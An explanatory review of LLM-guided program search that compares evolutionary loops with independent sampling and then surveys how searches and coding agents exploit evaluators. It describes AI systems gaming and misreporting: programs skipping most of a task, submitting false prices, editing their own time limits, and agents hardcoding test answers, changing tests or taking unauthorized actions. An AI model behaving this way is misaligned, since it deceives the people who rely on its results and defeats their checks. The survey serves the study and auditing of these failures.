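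FunSearch depended much less on its model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared Codey with StarCoder, an open code model, and concluded that the choice mattered little as long as the model had trained on enough code. This fits their view of the model as a source of variety, but it may also result from FunSearch's design. A stronger model has little room to do better when it writes one short function and is given almost no information about the problem.

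In their study of 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues compared two models, one of which cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token as the other. The expensive model usually reached good scores in fewer steps. On a fairly simple autocorrelation problem, however, the cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars in total. On Nikodym sets, a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, so more selection apparently could not make up for the weaker model as it had on the simple problem.

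Searches that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than searches that occasionally used a cheap one. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that the cheap model's ideas are worse on average but more varied, which helps because a search keeps only its best results. Measurements in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) support the related point that a change to the model can raise the average score of its programs while lowering the best score.

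### Twenty dollars per problem

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested three methods, each with a $20 budget, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve wasn't open to outsiders, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system from Sakana AI. Risi works at Sakana AI and Gideoni was an intern there, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little knowledge of the problems.

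One of the two simple methods was independent sampling, with up to 2,000 programs per problem. The other, *sequential sampling*, worked in rounds of 20 programs. Each new prompt included three programs from the previous round and their scores, but the loop picked these programs at random from those that had run without errors. After ten rounds, it started again without any earlier programs.

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. In each case two of these were ties in which all three methods reached the same value. Four of the nine problems give an idea of the differences:

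| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Lowest peak of a density (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |

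The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Sequential sampling matched AlphaEvolve's result on this problem, although it was never more likely to choose high-scoring programs as parents. If later rounds of sequential sampling improved on earlier ones, the improvement came mostly from the model reading three programs with their scores and writing a better one.

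The kissing number results are a reason not to read too much into these ties. None of the $20 searches came near AlphaEvolve's 593, or even the previously known 592. AlphaEvolve probably used a much larger budget and more knowledge of the problem, and methods that are equally good at finding 400 spheres might not be equally good at finding 593. Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold for larger budgets, and cite later work in which a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs, at hundreds of dollars per experiment. But they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may explain some of the closer results.

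The pattern was similar outside mathematics. On ten problems from programming contests, with 50 programs each, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine learning competitions, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialized system, on six, while independent sampling did so on only two. A first attempt at one of these competitions almost never runs without errors, because the data contain surprises that the description doesn't mention, so both methods needed an extra step in which the model read the error messages and repaired its program.

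### Counting tokens

A budget can be a number of proposals, tokens or dollars, and the choice affects how evolution compares with independent sampling. In evolution the prompt contains earlier programs, which tend to grow during a run, while the prompt for an independent sample contains only the task. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that an evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, about six times as many as an independent sample. A comparison with equal numbers of programs therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

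In their main experiment, they ran three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks with the model GPT-5 mini. Each combination of task and system had 40 runs of 200 proposals, for 600 runs in total. They also drew 8,000 independent samples for each task and compared the best scores at equal token cost, after removing programs that had exploited the evaluators. Evolution led independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations, and by 23–28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem.

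They repeated parts of the experiment with two other models. The ranges below cover the three evolutionary systems:

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 23–28% | 17–26% | |
| Circle packing | 1–4% | 1–7% | |
| Sending data between clouds | −1 to 5% | | 53–59% |
| Ordering database transactions | 2–4% | | 15–25% |
| Placing language models on servers | 0% | | 6–15% |

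With Gemini 2.5 Flash, every lead is larger than 5%. The small leads in the main experiment therefore depend on the model as well as the task, as Oved and colleagues acknowledge. Feedback might help Gemini 2.5 Flash more because its first attempts are weaker, but Oved and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The comparison also favors sampling by ending when the 8,000 samples run out. By then, evolution had used only about a fifth of the tokens in its full set of runs, and its scores were still rising. Sampling had nearly stopped improving, and on circle packing the last 4,000 samples added nothing. The researchers therefore describe their margins as lower bounds.

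They also conclude that evolution's advantage is often "an accounting artifact", but their own figures support this only weakly. Evolution's average lead was 9% with equal numbers of programs and 7% with equal tokens. The number of combinations with a lead of 5% or less rose from 11 to 12 with equal tokens, and most of the leads were small by either count.

### One run or forty

The same team had already questioned the usual way of comparing evolutionary systems in *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026). Papers often report one run per system, or at most three. The team ran each system 40 times and calculated the expected best score for every smaller number of runs. On the problem of sending data between clouds, EvoX ranked last of the three systems with one run each and first with 40, while OpenEvolve fell from second place to last.

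The best way to divide a budget of proposals also varied. With 800 for the problem of placing language models on servers, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 proposals each, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. OpenEvolve's split is closer to independent sampling, because each run uses little feedback before the loop restarts.

This weakens many of the other experiments. Three runs are enough to detect a large effect, such as every $20 search falling far short of 593 spheres, but not to rank systems whose scores differ slightly.

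Small percentage differences in score can also be misleading, as the averages for single runs show. On circle packing, the average EvoX run scored 2.614 after 200 proposals and used about 5 million tokens. The ratios in the token study imply that 8,000 independent samples, using about 48 million tokens, reached a best score of roughly 2.55. Feedback therefore achieved a higher score with about a tenth of the tokens, even though its final lead over sampling was at most 4%. That lead is also large for this problem, because AlphaEvolve improved on the human record of 2.634 by less than 0.1%.

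Gideoni's team got 2.632 from at most 2,000 independent samples with Gemini 2.5 Pro, much closer to the record than GPT-5 mini came with 8,000 samples. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different prompts and time limits, but it fits the idea that feedback adds less when the model proposing solutions is better.

### A loop that remembers one program

Beck and his co-authors at Oracle tested a loop without the islands, archives and elaborate rules for choosing parents used by AlphaEvolve and its imitators. Their method, *hill sampling*, draws a batch of edits to the best program so far. If one of the edited programs scores at least as high, the next batch starts from it. The loop discards the rest.

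Beck and colleagues compared hill sampling with repeated edits to the starting program, so the two methods differ only in whether the loop carries the best program forward. Each method ran three times per problem, using the same number of model calls and a model with downloadable weights. On circle packing, only versions of hill sampling reached the top scores. Hill sampling also found the best result on Paul Erdős's problem about the overlap between a function and its complement, although repeated editing did well on average. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, they found no significant difference.

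A 20-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, set a circle-packing record of 2.635983 after 14 rounds of 512 edits. It beat the previous record by less than one hundred-millionth, a margin with no practical importance, but the result shows that a simple loop can do as well as complicated ones on this problem.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, started from nearly the same simple loop and added the other parts one by one. A *harness* is the code around the model, here the outer loop. They tested 30 versions on 12 combinations of model and problem, using models of 3 billion to 120 billion parameters and more than 3.1 million model outputs. They ran the simple loop 30 or 100 times for each combination to measure how much its results vary by chance.

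No version of the loop was reliably better than the others across the 12 combinations. Choosing parents from a larger set of top programs gave no significant gain, and occasionally choosing any earlier program as a parent helped in some cases and hurt in others. Full versions of OpenEvolve generally ranked below simpler designs. It worked better to start several different loops, stop the weak ones early and give their budget to the rest, because early progress predicted the final score fairly well.

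These results are about the search machinery, not feedback, since even the simplest version in the study edits the best program so far. Islands and archives are supposed to help when two changes are useful only in combination. Either this happened rarely on these problems, or the models were good enough to make both changes at once. If most of the benefit comes from keeping one good program, the loop's part in the optimization is simple hill climbing, which takes only a few lines of code.

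### Credit that belongs to neither

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* reports ten new records from a run that used a minimal evolutionary loop and cost $28. The starting program, an ordinary numerical solver, had already beaten the previous record in all ten cases before the first paid model call. Across all 12 test cases, it accounted for about three quarters of the improvement on earlier records. The loop then raised the total score by another 1%, almost all of it in the first five rounds. The remaining nine rounds cost $22.76 and added 0.03%.

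A record is therefore little evidence of what the loop contributed without the starting program's score. The old records here were probably weak, since few people had competed to pack more than 100 circles of different sizes. For 26 and 32 circles, the same system only matched the known values.

Prompts can also have a large effect. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known result and several hints about good arrangements and useful software. In tests by Gideoni's team, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. The same hints made the simpler methods worse, and independent sampling's score dropped from 2.632 to 2.626. The researchers speculate that the hints correct mistakes typical of ShinkaEvolve. If each system in a comparison has its own prompt, researchers could easily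 mistake this kind of help for a better search algorithm.

Changing the problem's formulation had the largest effect. One problem is to find coefficients of a function that make a bound as low as possible. AlphaEvolve and the three $20 searches all lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then allowed more coefficients and rescaled the underlying polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With these changes, all three $20 searches reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as the earlier one. The old formulation had limited how low any search could get, and a human expert removed that limit.

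The time each program gets to run also affects the results. Hill sampling did much better when Beck's team allowed each program 20 seconds instead of 5. The extra time went to the numerical search inside the programs, so it didn't improve the model's proposals or the loop's selection. Experiments that swap only models or loops don't measure this part of the optimization.

### When feedback pays

Feedback is most valuable when a program can improve in many small steps and the score reflects each one. Oved's team gives this explanation for the Heilbronn problem, where editing a good program kept improving the score. Independent sampling was the weakest of the three $20 methods on that problem, which supports the explanation. On tasks where one good draft achieves nearly all of the possible improvement, a fresh sample is almost as useful as an edit and costs much less.

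Feedback also helps when fresh programs tend to fail for reasons the model can learn only by running them, as in the machine learning competitions. The useful information here is an error message, which a system can provide within a single session, without a population of programs.

Search helps much less when the score is noisy. Gideoni's team used several methods to design *scaffolds*, programs that call a language model several times to answer questions from a mathematics competition. During the search, each scaffold answered 90 questions, too few for a precise estimate of its accuracy. The winning scaffolds then did more than 10% worse on a held-out test, while a majority vote over repeated answers lost about 5%. Part of that 5% presumably reflects a harder test. The rest of the winners' decline would be expected from regressional Goodhart, since the searches had partly selected for luck.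 When the researchers evaluated the scaffolds more times, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 probability of beating the one from independent sampling, no better than chance.

Selecting programs by a precise score can still produce ones that do worse on new data. Smith tested programs from the DNA searches on data for 53 proteins that the searches hadn't used. The minimal loop had a clear lead in the search, but its best program scored 0.874 on the new data, compared with 0.876 for the best independent attempt and 0.877 for the full scientific method. In one run, the score on the new data rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699 while the search score kept rising.

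Smith concludes that language models do not reason their way past what they learned in training, and that automated research consists of sampling, selecting and recombining. The data don't support so broad a conclusion. The final comparison is between the best of about 200 independent attempts and the best of 256 programs from the loops, with both winners chosen by their scores on the new data. A tie between these two winners doesn't show how a typical run compares with a typical set of samples. The result also comes from one task, and a loop can't be expected to excel on a measure that its own score represents poorly.

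### Stronger proposers

More tokens can pay for more proposals or for more work on each one. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, compared these options on circle packing. Their system, Vesper, replaces the single model call with a session in which a coding agent reads files, runs tests and repairs its own errors. OpenEvolve, the comparison system, asked the same models for one answer at a time. Each search had 40 million tokens:

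| Model and system | Programs | Tokens per program | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenEvolve | 1,510 | 26,500 | 2.541 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Vesper | 452 | 89,600 | 2.636 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, OpenEvolve | 1,487 | 26,900 | 2.481 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, Vesper | 110 | 369,600 | 2.636 |

Vesper did better with far fewer programs, and even with the smaller model it beat OpenEvolve with the larger one. Vesper's tokens were more expensive, so the researchers also gave OpenEvolve the same budget, about $390, using the ordinary GPT-5.2 model. OpenEvolve then produced 4,239 programs, and its best score was 2.502. The evidence comes from two runs per version on a single task, and the systems differ in several ways, but a gap this large is unlikely to be luck.

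The program count understates how much searching Vesper does. An agent can evaluate and revise its program several times before submitting it, but the outer loop counts the whole session as one proposal. Vesper still uses feedback, but within each bounded session instead of between sessions. Ishibashi and colleagues also let agents consult a database of all earlier attempts, which brought no clear benefit.

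*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), a study of how searches progress with different models, finds that a model's basic ability is distinct from its effectiveness as a search operator. A model's rank on ordinary benchmarks is therefore an unreliable guide to how much it will contribute to improving programs.

As proposers improve, the loop generally adds less, and more of the trial and error goes unrecorded in the program database. FunSearch needed around a million proposals and AlphaEvolve thousands, while a coding agent can match AlphaEvolve's result on circle packing with a few hundred sessions.

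Independent sampling helps show where the optimization happens. Choosing the best of 8,000 programs can shift the output distribution by only about 8 nats. When independent sampling matches evolution, as it did for GPT-5 mini on the server problem, the loop's accumulated selection wasn't necessary, and whatever else made the winning program good came from the model, the prompt or the program's own search. The result also didn't require an aim that lasts from one call to the next, because independent samples share no memory. On the Heilbronn problem, where evolution kept a large lead, progress did accumulate between calls, and the loop stored it as readable code.

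## Recorded exploits of evaluators

Oved and colleagues compared evolution with independent sampling on five tasks, one of which was to order 300 database transactions so that they finish quickly. On that task, an evolved program scored five times as high as the best sampled one. The evolved program scheduled only three of the transactions, and the evaluator did not check whether the other 297 were included.

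The team discovered this by running the winning programs again and counting the transactions. Among programs that scheduled all 300, the best evolved score was 1.02 times the best sampled score instead of 5.06 times. They also looked for missing checks in the other evaluators:

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this | Effect on evolution's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
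| Ordering database transactions | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 | 5.06 became 1.02 |
| Sending data between clouds | No data sent | 2 of 113 | Under 0.1% |
| Sending data between clouds | A false price | 2 of 113 | 1.08 became 1.05 |
| Placing language models on servers | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 | None, because the team filtered these out |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |
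| Heilbronn triangles | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |

Only three runs ended with the transaction exploit, but it spread quickly where it appeared. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. If each run had a 1 in 40 chance of ending with the exploit, someone who ran 40 searches and kept the highest-scoring program would get the exploit about 64% of the time.

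The false price was harder to detect. The evaluator calculated the cost of a data transfer from a description of the network that the program itself submitted, so a program could deliver all the data but list connections as cheaper than they really were. Rerunning the program gave the same false price. The team caught it only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

The exploits also depended on the model. When the researchers repeated the transaction task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs they checked scheduled every transaction. However, three winners on the cloud task still misreported their price.

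### What other evaluators missed

A language model that reads a long text stores intermediate results for every token in the *KV cache*. The cache can take up more memory than the model's weights, so engineers look for rules that discard the least useful entries. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for such rules. Two runs produced rules that were supposed to discard 88% of the cache. With these rules, the model scored 95.6 on a test of how well it could still use the text, compared with 95.7 with its full cache.

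The researchers found this suspiciously close and checked which tokens the rules kept. They kept all of them. The cause was a few missing characters:

```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]   # returns the k best tokens
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)        # returns every token
```

The function moves the k best tokens to the end of a list, and `[-k:]` removes everything before them. Without `[-k:]`, no tokens leave the cache. The evaluator measured the quality of the answers but not the length of the list. After the researchers restored the missing `[-k:]`, the two rules scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the team's best rule.

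The same fault did more damage in a later run of 1,500 rounds, which took about a week of computing. By round 1,073 the search had found a good rule that used the same three signals as the team's best one. By round 1,264 a program that lacked the cut had overtaken it, and the search did not keep the good rule. This time the edit was in a part of the file that the comments marked as off limits. OpenEvolve's standard prompt doesn't mention such markings, and the software applied the edit anyway.

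Cheng and colleagues report several more cases from their experiments on computer systems. One program, meant to spread a language model's parts, called experts, over many chips, scored well on balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. The evaluator measured how evenly the load was spread but not whether every expert was placed on a chip, so the team then required at least one copy of each. In the cloud task, a program cut its cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data. Oved and colleagues, who took this task from the same benchmark, still found programs that sent no data at all.

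In a third task, a program had to place models on chips without exceeding the chips' memory. The language model deleted the variable that held the memory limit. A missing variable normally stops a program with an error, but this program caught the error and continued without a limit. In a fourth task, some candidates skipped a stage of the evaluation. Cheng and colleagues observed that exploits were more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite the whole file than when it could make only limited edits, though they give no rates.

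Evaluators in pure mathematics can have gaps too. Part of the "cheating phenomenon" that the team behind *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* observed came from checks that only approximated a condition. Suppose that a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

```
f(x) = 1000 · (x − 0.3) · (x − 0.4)
```

passes, because it is zero at 0.3 and 0.4 and positive at the other test points. At 0.35, however, it is −2.5. If negative values improve the score, a search will be drawn to functions that dip between the test points. A finer grid makes the dips narrower but doesn't rule them out, whereas a proof that the function is never negative would. The team also saw the search exploit unreliable answers from cheap language models that were part of an experiment. They don't report how often any of this happened.

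The researchers in all these cases noticed the problem themselves, but Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, learned of one from its readers. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves code for Nvidia's chips, and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outsiders tested the published programs, and one reported that a program with a claimed speedup of 150 times was about three times slower than ordinary code. Sakana then published a correction, which acknowledged that the search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check. The company also promised to revise the paper.

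FunSearch's programs also exploited their evaluators. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behavior in AI systems, includes an account from Novikov, who worked on both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. Some programs changed their own input or global variables. Others returned complex numbers where the evaluator expected ordinary ones, or vectors that were all the same. One program located the correct answer in memory and altered it to make it easier to match. Novikov thinks that searches over executable code are especially prone to such exploits because a program can interfere with the environment that runs it. These exploits don't threaten the cap set result, because checking it doesn't depend on FunSearch's code.

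### When a model is the evaluator

AlphaEvolve's users can have a language model grade qualities such as simplicity. Dharna and colleagues collected two anecdotes that show how such a grader can fail. The first concerns ACES, a system that evolves programming puzzles. One model wrote the puzzles, and a second labeled the skills each one required. ACES sorted the puzzles by these labels, with the goal of filling a grid with every combination of skills.

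In an experiment that started from only three puzzles, the first model began its code with a comment listing skills such as tree traversal, regardless of what the code did. The second model copied the skills from the comment. Most of the grid filled with simple, unrelated scripts, so the system seemed to be producing a huge variety of puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

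Rainbow Teaming is an evolutionary search for prompts that make a chatbot respond unsafely. At first, it favored prompts whose responses a classifier rated as more likely to be unsafe. Some prompts were so strange that the classifier labeled safe responses to them as unsafe, and these prompts filled the search's archive although they didn't work on the chatbot. The team switched to a judge that compares responses with one another, which was harder to exploit.

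### Exploits before language models

Evolutionary searches without language models also exploit their evaluators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which Lehman, Clune and colleagues published in 2020, collects many older examples, and *AI Finds A Way* is its sequel. In 1994, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for how fast their center of mass moved horizontally, hoping that they would learn to walk. Some instead evolved into tall, rigid towers that produced this motion by falling over.

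In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell set out to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, on a board of switches and transistors. The target frequency was 25,000 cycles per second. To make the task difficult, they left out the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated wildly. The circuit was a radio receiver whose wiring acted as an antenna and picked up signals from computers in the laboratory. These signals were stable enough over the evaluator's 2-millisecond measurement to count as oscillation.

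An experiment by Claus Wilke and colleagues in 2001 looks even more like deception. They studied small programs that copy themselves. To prevent mutations from speeding up the copying, they tested every mutant in a separate environment and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying still got faster, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs used in the test and to resume outside it.

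These programs had no model of the test or of the researchers, though one would assume that a person who behaved this way knew about the test and wanted to pass it. The filter removed fast mutants that copied themselves during the test and left those that happened to stop copying, so over many generations the mutants that stopped took over. The same process can operate in AlphaEvolve's outer loop. Behavior that looks like hiding from an evaluator is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of an intention to hide.

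### Selected and deliberate exploits

A *selected exploit* occurs when a model makes an ordinary mistake that happens to raise the score and the loop keeps the faulty program. In a *deliberate exploit*, the model uses knowledge of how the program will be graded to write one that scores well without doing the task. Calling an exploit deliberate doesn't imply that the model is conscious or has an aim that lasts beyond a single episode. The distinction matters for locating the optimization because the loop is enough to produce a selected exploit, whereas a deliberate one requires a capable model.

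The missing characters in the cache rule look like an accidental error that selection kept because it scored well. Leaving out a short piece of code is a common slip, and Poudel's team used mid-sized Qwen models, including a version for the long run that doesn't reason before answering. The slip determined the result of three runs, but an accident could do this because each run involved hundreds of proposals and gave the faulty program the top score. Many of FunSearch's exploits probably arose in the same way. Its prompt contains neither the evaluator's code nor any scores, so the model had little basis for writing a program to suit the evaluator.

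The deleted memory limit is harder to classify. Removing a limit and suppressing the resulting error looks deliberate, but it may be an accident that scored well. A model that retypes a whole file can easily drop a variable, and Cheng and colleagues note that GPT-5, one of their main models, tends to write a lot of code for handling unusual cases. The misleading comments in ACES are also ambiguous, though Dharna and colleagues call them lies. The prompt asked for a puzzle with particular skills, and a model that merely repeated the request in a comment would have produced the same effect.

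The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that runs machine learning experiments and writes papers about them, provides a clearer case. Its code had a two-hour time limit. When an experiment ran over, the model edited the limit itself, raising it to four hours, instead of making the experiment faster. The model may still have treated the limit as an ordinary setting, since it could edit the file that contained it.

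Tests designed to observe this behavior provide better evidence. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems. Each agent could read and edit the problem, its solution file, some of the test cases and the script that ran them. The researchers hid the other test cases, used language models to look for cheating, and reviewed suspicious solutions themselves.

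They also separated out nine problems with faulty tests. In some of these, several answers are correct but the test accepts only one. An honest solution will probably fail such a test, however well written it is.

| Behavior | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded answers, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the tests, 145 sound problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
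| Used a shortcut that isn't a general solution, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hardcoded answers, 9 faulty problems | 44% | 33% | 22% |

A program hardcodes answers when it recognizes particular test cases and returns the expected outputs, or reads those outputs from the test file. This is very unlikely to be accidental, because the program must use the contents of the tests. Hardcoding was rare on the sound problems. All three agents did it on the faulty problems, but there were only nine of these, so the percentages represent four, three and two cases.

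The agents didn't consistently pursue a high score. When Claude hardcoded answers on sound problems, it covered only a few test cases and usually failed even the visible tests. In many cases it then tried to write a proper solution. Gemini deleted the testing script several times, but its solutions were correct each time. Gabor and colleagues think training had taught Gemini to clean up its own test files.

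The researchers then ran ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a common setup and found no significant overall trend in cheating over time, though Anthropic's newer, more capable reasoning models cheated less than its earlier ones. Because the problems stayed the same, the researchers can't rule out that the cheating has only moved to harder tasks.

*Background*, a November 2025 note from NIST, the US standards agency, collects similar cases from other evaluations. In January 2025 METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI models, observed models trying, often successfully, to change tests or scoring code or to gain access to the answers. Models tested by the company Scale AI looked up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks. Agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark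 of real software bugs, searched a project's version history for information about later versions of the code.

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic went further and made the tasks in common benchmarks impossible. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. This trend conflicts with the decline among Anthropic's models in *EvilGenie*, although the two studies used different tasks and sets of models. In both studies, cheating became much more common when an honest attempt couldn't succeed.

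NIST defines cheating by the test designer's intent and doesn't try to determine whether the model understood that it was cheating, because a loophole makes a measurement wrong whether or not the model meant to use it. The same reasoning applies to a program that schedules three transactions. But this definition groups exploits that arose through selection with deliberate ones, so counts of cheating based on it can't show where the optimization happened.

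For code search, these findings matter most when the proposer is itself an agent. An agent like the ones in Vesper can read files and run tests before it submits a program, so it can find and use a loophole within one session, before the outer loop has selected anything. A model that answers one request and never sees the evaluator has little opportunity to exploit it deliberately.

### Feedback in the prompt

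Even without tools, a model can receive information about the score if its prompt includes feedback on earlier attempts. Alexander Pan and colleagues studied this in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), using models of the GPT-4 generation. In one experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote a social media post to make it more engaging, and each prompt contained feedback on earlier versions. Over several rounds the posts became more engaging and more toxic, although the model's weights stayed fixed. In another experiment, error messages from simulated tools led agents to take actions that the user hadn't authorized, such as moving money between accounts.

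The researchers called this *in-context reward hacking*. The toxic posts differ from the three-transaction schedule because they really did score better on engagement, and the score did not measure the harm. Later in 2024, Jane Pan and colleagues found a closer parallel when they had a model revise essays using a model judge's ratings. The ratings rose, but human readers saw no matching improvement.

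These experiments are old for this field, and newer models may respond differently. AlphaEvolve still uses the mechanism they describe, since its prompts contain earlier programs and their scores. A model with frozen weights can therefore adapt to a flawed score during a run, while the loop also selects programs by that score.

### The exploits nobody noticed

Most of the exploits above were noticed because they were conspicuous. One program was five times better than its rivals, and another seemed to discard 88% of a cache with no ill effect. A program that gains 3% through a loophole looks like a normal success. The false price in the cloud task produced a gain of about that size, and Oved and colleagues found it only because they audited the winners. Most reports of discoveries don't include such an audit.

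Systematic checks also miss things. Gabor and colleagues reviewed every solution that their detectors flagged but only a sample of the rest, so their rates are lower bounds. In three cases, Claude's shortcuts also passed the hidden tests, because those tests had the same gaps as the visible ones. CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, found cheating in old logs of its own tests. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, there were too many logs for people to read in full, so language models searched them first and people then confirmed the cases where cheating had succeeded.

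An evaluator can also have a flaw that earlier algorithms never exploited. In one anecdote from Dharna and colleagues, a program learning to play the game NetHack had to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in a dungeon. The evaluator recorded success 40% of the time, which was unprecedented, but the program had been staying on the first level and eating a mold that causes hallucinations. The hallucinations make monsters look like other characters, and the evaluator accepted any monster that looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had used the same evaluator without finding this exploit. The researchers suspect that their method, which used a language model to reward apparent progress, explored the game more thoroughly.

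Nobody knows how many exploits went unnoticed, so the published cases can't show how often code search produces exploits or whether those found through selection outnumber deliberate ones. Deliberate exploits could be overrepresented or underrepresented in these cases. A model that reasons in writing may leave a record of what it did, which makes a deliberate exploit easier to identify. But a model that knows how its program will be graded could also avoid suspicion by keeping its score plausible.

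The radio circuit needed no language model, and the faulty cache rules probably needed only a careless one, so selection can produce an exploit even when the proposer isn't aiming for one. The agents in *EvilGenie* hardcoded answers in single sessions, with no population or outer loop, so a model can also exploit an evaluator without evolutionary selection. An exploiting program found at the end of a run could therefore have arisen either way. Determining which would require tracing the program's ancestry to the first proposal that used the loophole and checking what the model had seen and written at that point.

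## Systems in which the model trains on, runs or rewrites the search

Researchers can trace an exploit to its first ancestor when the model is frozen and every attempt passes through the outer loop, as in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. Many newer systems don't meet one of these conditions. In some, the model's weights are updated using the scores. In others, an agent does most of its searching before it submits anything, or the search rewrites the agent, the evaluator or the selection rule.

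### Training on the scores

In AlphaEvolve, a successful program can influence later proposals only by appearing in a prompt. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) also trains the model during the search. It samples and scores a batch of edits, then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the model's weights so that edits like the successful ones become more likely. As a result, the same prompt is more likely to produce a successful edit late in the run than at the start.

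In the earlier example of a program that needs 15 changes, raising the chance of each change from 1% to 10% cut the average number of attempts from 1,500 to 150. Training the model could produce a similar speedup. The database would fill with the same sort of improving programs with or without training, so someone who looked only at the database could easily credit selection for a speedup that came from training.

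Wang and colleagues slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's circle packing with an 8-billion-parameter model. Across two models and four problems, searches that trained the model beat searches with frozen weights. The trained models also made faster progress on problems they hadn't trained on. Circle-packing programs don't help with an unrelated problem, so this improvement must have come from the weights.

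Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a search needs only one excellent program. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the model to increase a different quantity:

```
J = ln E[exp(β · score)]
```

Suppose one version of a model always scores 0.8, while another scores 0.7 nine times out of ten and 1.0 the tenth time. The first has the better average, 0.8 against 0.73. But with β = 20, J is 16.0 for the first and 17.7 for the second, so training favors the version that occasionally does very well. FunSearch's Boltzmann selection also weights scores exponentially, but it uses the result to choose parents, whereas here the weighting changes the model that proposes candidates.

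Yuksekgonul and colleagues reached 0.380876 on Erdős's overlap problem, where lower is better, using an open model and a few hundred dollars. AlphaEvolve had reached 0.380924, which improved on the best human result by only 0.000003. The improvement over AlphaEvolve is 16 times as large, though still tiny.

A third system trains the model before the search instead of during it. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a model for machine learning engineering, the work of building programs that learn from data and make predictions. The search uses four operations: drafting a program, improving one, debugging one, and combining two. The researchers trained the model on these operations across 5,758 tasks, with rewards from running the code. They removed tasks that overlapped with their test benchmarks.

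On a benchmark of past machine learning competitions, with 12 hours per task and the same search loop, training raised the average medal rate from 39.39% to 60.61%. A second benchmark allows a rough comparison of the model's and the loop's contributions. Switching from another loop to the new one, with the model fixed, raised the share of tasks that matched the best published result from 20% to 50%, and switching to the trained model raised it from 50% to 70%. The loop therefore still contributed a lot, even though the model had been trained for the search.

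The project's smaller models also learned unwanted behavior in training, such as submitting shuffled sample answers. Each task comes with a sample file that shows the required format, so a shuffled copy is a valid entry that requires no machine learning.

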